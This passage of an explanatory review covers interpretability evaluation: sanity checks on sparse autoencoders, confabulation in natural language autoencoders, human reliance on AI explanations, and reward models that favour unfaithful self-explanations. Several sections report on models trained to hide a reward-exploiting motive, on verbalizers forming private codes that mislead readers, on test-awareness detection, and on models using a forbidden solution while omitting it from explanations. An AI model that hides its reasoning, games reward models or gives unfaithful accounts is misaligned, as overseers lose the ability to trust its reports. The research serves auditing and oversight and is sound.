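| Noise control | Near chance | High in every layer |

The evidence for learning comes from latents that respond to many different tokens and still have labels that predict their activity. High entropy alone is not enough, because the noise control has it too. Low entropy doesn't rule out learning either, since detecting a single word may be useful in a trained model. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones.

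Agreement across seeds may be a better sign of learning than a readable label, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and different SAE settings, so the comparison is only indirect.

### Good scores without the true features

Heap and colleagues randomized the model and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead used a trained model and randomized part of the SAE. Before that, they tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with known features.

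The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Many earlier tests had used only about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models often have 32 times as many latents as dimensions, or more. Each SAE had the correct dictionary size and L0. Korznikov and colleagues compared four designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. They measured reconstruction by the share of variance explained:

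1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (total variance of the data)

When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, which shows that the data contained enough information to find them. The other three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE, for instance, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. These SAEs reconstructed the data fairly well using latents that mostly didn't match the features.

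In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

An SAE can rebuild much of these data while missing most of the features, because the most common 9 per cent of features should account for about 60 per cent of all feature activity. This matters for anyone using an SAE to look for rare behaviour, since failing to capture the concepts they need may add little to the reconstruction error.

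The artificial features were active independently of each other, unlike those in a real model. But Korznikov and colleagues also tried a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again recovered features best. The other designs explained much of the variance but recovered features poorly.

### Scoring an SAE that is partly random

For their tests on language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions:

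- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent's direction keeps its random starting value, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- **Frozen encoder.** The random vectors that determine what each latent responds to stay fixed, while the activation threshold and decoder learn.

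If the usual scores reflect how well an SAE has learned a model's features, an ordinary SAE should do much better than these. Korznikov and colleagues used four measures: explained variance, auto-interpretability, *probing* and *editing*. Probing finds the single latent that best separates texts with a given concept from texts without it. Editing changes latents to alter one fact and leave related facts alone. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

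These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

To score auto-interpretability, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 latents from each SAE and predicted each latent's activity on 100 passages, half of which activated it. In Korznikov and colleagues' headline comparison, a restricted SAE scored 0.87 on this test and a fully trained one scored 0.90. The restricted SAE scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 on both.

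The paper's claim that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones is too strong. The headline figures use the best restricted version for each measure, so the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, and they explained significantly more variance in all 30.

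Some gaps are still strikingly small. Guessing would give a probing accuracy of 0.5, so the frozen decoder kept 87 per cent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some latents will match a concept by chance when there are tens of thousands to choose from.

#### What the restricted SAEs can still learn

An auto-interpretability score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn to activate one latent on dates and another on measurements, even if their decoder directions are arbitrary, so freezing the decoder does not make the labels random. A high score for such an SAE shows that the score does not depend on decoder directions, but it is little evidence about whether readable activity arises without learning.

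The frozen encoder is a better test of readability, and it did worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7. Even those latents responded to activations from a trained language model. The model may already place related texts close together, in which case a random vector could pick out a meaningful group.

A soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. If r is a latent's random starting direction, the latent can move to

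d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A latent with a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature would therefore be far closer to it than chance allows. Korznikov and colleagues prove that a feature is extremely unlikely to lie close enough to any starting direction for a latent to match it exactly. This does not rule out useful partial matches.

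They also raised the required similarity to 0.95. Explained variance fell to 69.1 per cent, but probing accuracy was still 0.637 and the editing score 0.681. Even at this limit, a latent can have a similarity of up to 0.31 with a feature at right angles to its starting direction, so the fully frozen decoder is the clearest test of whether directions matter.

Directions did seem to matter for editing. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In one Llama comparison, a restricted SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained one. Scores this close to 0.5 can hardly distinguish a good SAE from a useless one. At the Gemma layer in the table, where scores could differ more, the SAE with a frozen decoder had only about a quarter of the trained SAE's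 advantage over doing nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the encoder learns to select useful combinations from a large random dictionary, but do not claim to have confirmed this. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. After 5 per cent of training, one ordinary SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, although its decoder directions had moved little. If many directions stay close to their random starting values, this could help explain why SAEs with different seeds share so few latents, and why longer training increases the overlap.

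### Scores that separate trained SAEs from untrained ones

More demanding tests can detect the difference, at least for image models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) replaced labels from a language model with attributes that people had marked in photographs, such as a bird's striped belly. For each attribute, they searched for up to three latents that together were active on the images showing it. Using several latents makes it possible to match an attribute even if one latent responds to stripes and another to bellies.

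A match could still come from something that merely accompanies the attribute, such as a forest background. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to create pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. If a bird's plain breast becomes spotted, latents for "spotted breast" should switch on and latents for "plain breast" should switch off. Their score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

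where Δ_add is the average change in whether the latents for the added attribute are active, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. Latents that always respond correctly score 2, and latents that never respond score 0.

The matching score and TAPAScore both fell clearly when an untrained SAE or random activations replaced the trained SAEs, and TAPAScore dropped almost to zero. A common measure of whether each latent responds to similar images barely changed. Another measure, of whether an SAE keeps similar images close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

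The two new scores did not always agree. On bird photographs, larger TopK SAEs generally matched the annotations better, but TAPAScore peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. Larger dictionaries have more latents that can match an annotation by chance, and even untrained SAEs matched better as their dictionaries grew.

This is evidence that training an SAE can produce latents that respond to the right concepts. It doesn't show that auto-interpretability scores are reliable, because Klotz and colleagues did not test them. Their untrained SAE is also an easier baseline to beat than a partly frozen one, and the underlying image models were always trained. TAPAScore measures how latents respond when the picture changes. It doesn't test whether the model uses those latents, because the researchers did not change them to see how the model's output was affected.

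### Whether readable SAEs are better for steering

Steering does test an effect on the output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each SAE's auto-interpretability score with how well its latents could steer the model. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), obedience to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and combined the ratings as

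steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A low rating on any of the three pulls the whole score down, so fluent text that ignores the concept does badly.

Kendall's rank correlation between readability and steering was 0.298, which means that in a random pair of the SAEs, the more readable one was better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 of about 50, but slightly negative among those with an L0 of 520 or 820. So readability is some evidence that an SAE will be useful for steering, mainly when few latents are active.

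A weak link is to be expected if a label describes only the inputs that activate a latent. A latent could detect legal language perfectly without making the model write any. Its label would correctly describe the input but mislead anyone who took it to describe the latent's effect.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328. The correlation between an SAE's readability and its percentage improvement was −0.069, not clearly different from zero. They conclude that the gap between readability and usefulness widens among the most effective latents. But an SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain, so this correlation does not show whether the more readable SAEs still steered better after selection.

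### Human readers and the AI's mistakes

These scores use language models as a cheap substitute for human readers, but the two can disagree. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that explanations language models wrote for wrong answers made those answers look correct both to people and to other language models. Yet the language models' ratings of fluency, correctness and convincingness had no significant correlation with people's ratings, and people agreed poorly with each other.

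Asking people whether they like an explanation also doesn't measure how it affects their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 students visual puzzles in which they had to choose the missing panel of a pattern. The students first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their answer after each. The explanation was either a paragraph from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map for a network trained on such puzzles.

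| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

Another experiment divided 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten puzzles. One group worked alone, and the other four saw AI answers that were wrong on four of the ten. The group that also read a written explanation corrected 13 of the 80 mistakes it was shown (16.2 per cent). The group that instead saw the probability the AI gave to each option corrected 30 of 80 (37.5 per cent).

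The four groups with AI help did not differ significantly in error correction (p = .055) or overall accuracy, even though the effect on error correction looks large. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Cohen and colleagues were less cautious in an earlier abstract, where they wrote that explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from AI errors". SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that the first version of the paper was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, and that the researchers replaced the title and the stronger claims in August 2026.

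The pattern reversed on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people saw answers from ChatGPT-5, which were again wrong on four questions out of ten. Those who read its explanations got 72.5 per cent of the questions right, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only its answers and 55.5 per cent for those who read explanations by human experts. They also corrected more of the mistakes than the other groups did, though still only 47.5 per cent.

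Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written problems better than visual ones. A reader can compare a claim about an argument with the passage on the page, but has to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. The two experiments also used different AI systems, so the type of problem may not be the only cause of the difference in results. People's ratings of how well they understood the explanations poorly reflected that difference, averaging 4.10 out of 5 for the puzzles and 4.40 for the LSAT, even though readers corrected almost three times as many mistakes on the LSAT.

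Other studies also find that explanations can increase agreement with an AI without improving decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found no apparent benefit from explanations over simply showing the AI's confidence. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study of people screening entries to a social impact competition. AI recommendations alone improved their decisions. People followed recommendations with written explanations more often, but these did not improve their decisions. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

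Few experiments vary how persuasive an explanation is and measure the effect on people's decisions, according to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Such experiments would show more directly whether persuasiveness itself causes people to miss mistakes.

Readers in the LSAT study, like the doctor with a list of evidence for each diagnosis, could check whether an argument supported an answer, but not whether ChatGPT-5 had used that argument. So even the LSAT result is not evidence that people can recognize a faithful explanation.

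## Text descriptions of activations trained by reconstruction

An SAE turns an activation into a list of latents that someone still has to label, while a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) turns the activation directly into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presented it to the public as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Anyone can read the resulting text, but the main evidence that it is right is that a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

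### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation h in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The *reconstructor* reads only z and returns a vector, AR(z). Training tries to make the average squared error small:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

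Researchers scale all activations to length 1, then report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), as they do for SAEs. A reconstructor that always outputs the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because its output is a vector that can be compared with the activation h. The verbalizer outputs text, so it learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and each description z receives the reward −‖h − AR(z)‖². Training then makes the higher-reward descriptions more likely.

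An unmodified copy of the model was never trained to read an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next word. The verbalizer was then trained to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor was trained to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though their FVE increased. Training also penalizes large changes in the verbalizer's word probabilities from their values after the warm start.

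The text is readable because of the warm start and the penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that the objective does not require the text to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation.

### How little truth a good reconstruction needs

Suppose a verbalizer always swapped the words "mouse" and "rabbit". A reconstructor that learned to swap them back would rebuild every activation as well as before, but a human reader would be wrong about both animals. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that any consistent relabelling the reconstructor can undo leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, so no score can guarantee what a reader will learn from the text.

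Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the NLA's descriptions did not contain information hidden in word order or style. These tests could miss a swap of meanings, though, because translating a sentence about a mouse into French does not change its subject.

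Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tried to produce a misleading NLA deliberately. They trained one NLA for the model Qwen2.5 7B in the normal way. For another, they told Claude to replace its summaries with statements that were related to the text but false. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text:

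| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuild activations almost equally well, but one makes about ten times as many true claims as the other. Their reconstructions may be similar partly because Claude usually quoted the snippet's last word correctly even when told to lie. Descriptions normally end with a paragraph about that word, and an NLA that Zhang and Turner trained on this final paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also help if they vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn. The experiment used one small model and a small dataset, and Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes far more true claims than either NLA in the experiment.

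### Which claims are false

To study these false claims, or *confabulations*, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against the passage. According to Zhang and Turner, 64 per cent of the NLA's claims about themes were correct, but only 28 per cent of those about names and other entities and 24 per cent of those about details. The errors were usually related to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real-sounding source that the passage never mentions.

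Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the passage worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both differences were noisy, and they describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on individual claims.

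Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed claims instead of deleting them, for example by replacing one city with another and leaving the rest of the description alone. In Anthropic's public NLA for Qwen2.5 7B, changing a specific claim measurably affected the reconstruction for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims. Paraphrasing the whole description preserved 89 per cent of the reconstruction score, while masking its content words preserved 4 per cent. The score therefore depends on the description's general subject and hardly at all on particular facts.

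The 2 per cent is a lower bound, because the test also misses facts that the activation contains. But Dingeto also found that simple classifiers could recover few specific facts from the activation. This suggests that confabulation could arise when the warm start has trained the verbalizer to write about names and quotations but the activation holds only a rough subject, so the verbalizer has to make up the rest.

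#### Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens

Anthropic's researchers trust a claim more when it appears in the descriptions of several nearby activations. To test this practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

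This is better evidence for stability than agreement between SAE seeds usually provides, because the researchers could check which of the recurring claims were true. However, recurrence may partly be a sign that a claim is general, since a theme such as Korean history is likely to recur more often than a particular king, and themes are also more often true. The test also covered only claims about the input text, so it doesn't show that a recurring claim about the model's intentions is more likely to be true.

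An error can also recur if it comes from the verbalizer. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every one of Claude's summaries with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its descriptions, whatever the activation. Judged by repetition alone, it would have seemed the most trustworthy claim. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, probably because descriptions have a length limit and a sentence that never changes gives no information about h. Recurrence is therefore better evidence for a claim after reinforcement learning than before it. But the reward does not discourage a false claim that varies with the activation and helps to reconstruct it.

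### Identifying a state without explaining it

A description with no invented details might still explain nothing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, consider a description that links a state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and also presents it as the model's decision to soften bad news. The part about words *identifies* the state by helping the reconstructor locate it roughly in activation space, while the part about bad news *characterizes* the state by describing what it does. If the words alone are enough to locate the activation, deleting the part about bad news would not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing that part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only by how far the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

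The score thus rewards both parts for helping to find the activation. Šekrst and Geld accept that a characterizing phrase can help, but argue that the score then rewards it for where it moves the vector, not for being true. An intervention could tell the three versions apart, because only one predicts what the model will do if someone suppresses the state.

They apply the same reasoning to the deletion experiment. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment never tested a claim about what a state does. They also argue that a measure of truth would penalize all false claims equally, whereas the reconstructor penalized false claims less when they were close to the subject. This part of the argument is weaker, because a score that tracked truth would also give such claims some credit. For example, a false claim that a passage cites a certain Korean chronicle still correctly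 indicates that the passage is about Korean history.

#### The independent checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not rely on reconstruction to establish their main findings. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor:

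Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common. But the behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

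Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments connect a state to the model's choice. They point out that the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and all three would respond to the steering the same way. This is a fair objection to calling the state a "belief", but the result still rules out a description that locates the state yet has nothing to do with the answer.

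Other checks compared unedited descriptions with separate evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate analysis of SAE features supported this.

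#### Whether a model suspects a test

An NLA would be most valuable where no such check is available. The main example is detecting whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions indicated this suspicion on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Because nobody can observe the suspicion directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied three things that ought to affect it. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from representations of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The NLA measure generally moved in the expected direction each time.

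Šekrst and Geld reply that a state which registers artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would behave the same way. One of the researchers' examples supports them. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, but a model could recognise the format of a programming problem without concluding that someone is testing it. The steering experiment is harder to explain this way, because its vectors came from prompts that explicitly stated that a test was under way. It shows that the NLA can report that information when researchers put it into the activations, but not that it was there before.

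#### The auditing game

A model deliberately trained to have a hidden motive provides a firmer test, because the correct answer is known. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It then taught the model to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover this motive. With an NLA but no access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools. The NLA was trained only on generic text.

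In this case the researchers knew that the descriptions named the correct cause. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit, so some of what it wrote could have come from information about the invented documents in its own weights, not from the activation. NLAs trained at a later layer of the same model did not mention reward models, which is some evidence that the activation mattered. The source of the information makes little difference to an auditor looking for a lead, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model was computing when it gave a particular answer.

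#### Whether descriptions state causes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations of ordinary behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". An AI predictor saw the original conversation and judged whether an edit such as renaming the parameters would change the behaviour. It was no more accurate with access to NLA descriptions or SAEs than with the conversation alone.

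The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour it led to. But of the edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6 per cent had descriptions stating that the feature caused it. This is close to a direct measurement of the gap Šekrst and Geld describe.

The information may not be in the activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, raise this possibility after a similar test, which checked whether an NLA's descriptions showed if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Longer training and better NLA designs did not improve the results. But Denamganaï found that the activations did contain this information in two other models. A simple classifier could tell from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, while the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

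Denamganaï also found that readers learn less about the conversation itself than they might think. Given a description, they could usually tell which of several conversations it came from, but they did much worse at choosing between a true account of one conversation and close copies with one or two false claims. On this second task, an uninformed ranking scores 0 per cent and a perfect one scores 100 per cent. A language model that read the descriptions scored 12 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. The same model scored 92 to 100 per cent when it read the conversation instead.

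### What more training does

In two studies, training did not reduce confabulation, even though deleting true claims hurts reconstruction most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that it rose when they trained NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. They combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults into one index, whose correlation with FVE over training was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. Any two quantities that rise together during training will be correlated, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation. Unsupported claims are also not always false, since an activation can contain guesses that the text does not state.

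Over the same period, the descriptions became more informative. Lek and colleagues compared pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how many times more probable the right answer to "Who lent the book?" became when a judge was given the description of the correct text rather than the other text's. Early in training, the typical ratio rose from between 2 and 3 to between 3 and 11. A description can therefore get better at conveying one fact while inventing several others. For a text that gave a singer's real name, one NLA's output correctly indicated that a real name was coming but included three different wrong names.

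#### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. For vectors of length 1, the squared error between h and a guess u is 2 − 2(h · u). If μ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

so nothing about those activations matters except their average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that means "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero. The lowest error is 2, exactly as it would be with no description.

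Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, "east or west" now settles the matter, and the verbalizer earns a reward for it. The table shows the percentage of claims that the source text did not support:

| | Anthropic's public NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
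|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus 8B | none | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful as the others for answering questions about the text, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues note that the new reward does not guarantee that the text supports a description's claims or that the description faithfully explains the model's mechanism.

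#### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing measured how useful NLAs were for auditing over 500 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B. Every score improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to hide, but got worse at describing how the model had solved a maths problem and at revealing when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the verbalizer drops information that helps an auditor in favour of information that helps the reconstructor.

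NLA descriptions can nonetheless reveal things the model does not report. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3 8B guessed an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's period more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself.

To reduce confabulation, Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 50 more steps with a second reward, which a language model raised for true claims and lowered for false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear loss was in detecting concepts they had injected into the activations. Applying the reward throughout training worked less well, because the NLA made fewer false claims by saying less. For a notice about a Korean language event, the ordinary NLA had invented a link to a university in Chicago, while the NLA trained with the reward throughout described an academic event in a "likely university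 setting".

The judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations. It was instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, so these were neither rewarded nor penalized. The extra training therefore corrects only the errors that a reader could have caught. It may even make the remaining errors more believable, because they now appear among accurate statements. The same risk arises when reward models judge self-explanations.

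#### Changing the model instead

Dingeto tried to fix the verbalizer by rewarding claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up only because the verbalizer rearranged its sentences, and a separate audit found no improvement.

He then studied small models trained on template stories, where he knew every fact. In all five normal runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. When a story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, for example, the verbalizer wrote that Mia was at a market with a mirror, and changing either false word made the reconstruction worse. To confirm that these were codes, Dingeto used a reconstructor that had never trained with this verbalizer. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims still affected it. Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in one of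 the two public NLAs he tested, but it did not explain why readers had trouble recognising true accounts.

Dingeto's proposed remedy, RECAP, trains the model under study alongside simple classifiers that read chosen facts from its activations, so that those facts stay easy to read. In the story models, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia 160M, a small language model trained on real text, 44 to 46 per cent of the words a verbalizer reported were in the text, against about 6 per cent without RECAP. A classifier that read the activation directly did even better, so it is a useful check on what the verbalizer writes.

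RECAP works only for facts chosen in advance, and most of its benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. Like retraining a model to have sparse attention, it also changes the model, so the clearer account describes the retrained model rather than the original. RECAP ensures that an activation contains a fact, but not that the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed, so a verbalizer could correctly report facts that the model made almost no use of.

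## Rewarding models for convincing explanations of themselves

An NLA's reward depends on the activation it has to describe, but language models that explain their own answers usually learn under a weaker check. Developers score a model's responses with a *reward model*, a second network trained to imitate people's preferences, and train the model to write responses that score well. The reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the response. If a model copies an answer from a solution sheet and then writes a tidy derivation, the response may be word for word what it would have written after solving the problem, in which case it gets the same score.

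The score is R(x, e, y), where x is the prompt, e is the explanation and y is the answer. Its inputs don't include the computation that led to y, so it cannot reward an explanation for describing that computation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists "faithfulness bias" alongside a bias towards length, and traces both to the tension between optimizing a proxy and improving the reasoning itself.

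A judge with this blind spot does little harm unless it scores true explanations lower than false ones. Suppose a model always copies from the sheet, and its explanation mentions this nine times out of ten. A judge that marks down any mention of copying then picks the best of 16 responses. The chance that at least one of them leaves out the sheet is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, so the reader sees the omission about 81 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, even though the model has not changed.

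Choosing among finished explanations, as in this example, affects only what the reader sees. Training the explainer changes how a model writes about an answer it has already given. Training the explained model also changes how it reaches the answer, which can make its explanations more or less faithful. If the model learns to derive its answers carefully, an explanation that describes a careful derivation becomes true, but the model may instead learn to rely on something its explanations never mention. These cases are hard to separate when the same network produces both the answer and the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that merely asking for an explanation may influence the decision.

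### A solution the model was told not to use

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (*Truthful or Fabricated?*, 2025) built two tasks in which the true account is the less attractive one. In Math Book, a model has to solve an algebra problem. The prompt includes a small "math book" that contains the problem's solution, along with an instruction not to use the book's solutions. In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun for a sentence such as "The client called the toolmaker after hearing a good review of ___ service and products". The model is instructed to avoid stereotypes about professions.

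They ran each prompt again with the cue removed to find out whether Llama 3.1 8B used the forbidden information. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, and the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Even before selection, the model's accuracy on Math Book was 18.1 percentage points higher with the solution present, while the share of explanations that mentioned it differed by only 1.6 points.

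They then sampled 16 responses to each prompt and let a reward model with 27 billion parameters pick the best:

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: explanations that mention the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: explanations that mention the bias | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The Math Book result is weaker evidence than it looks, because selection made correct answers more common without clearly increasing the model's dependence on the solution. A judge that prefers correct answers will also select more of them when the solution is missing, and the advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The evidence is stronger in BiasQA, where the gap between prompts with and without the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points while mentions rose by only 7 points.

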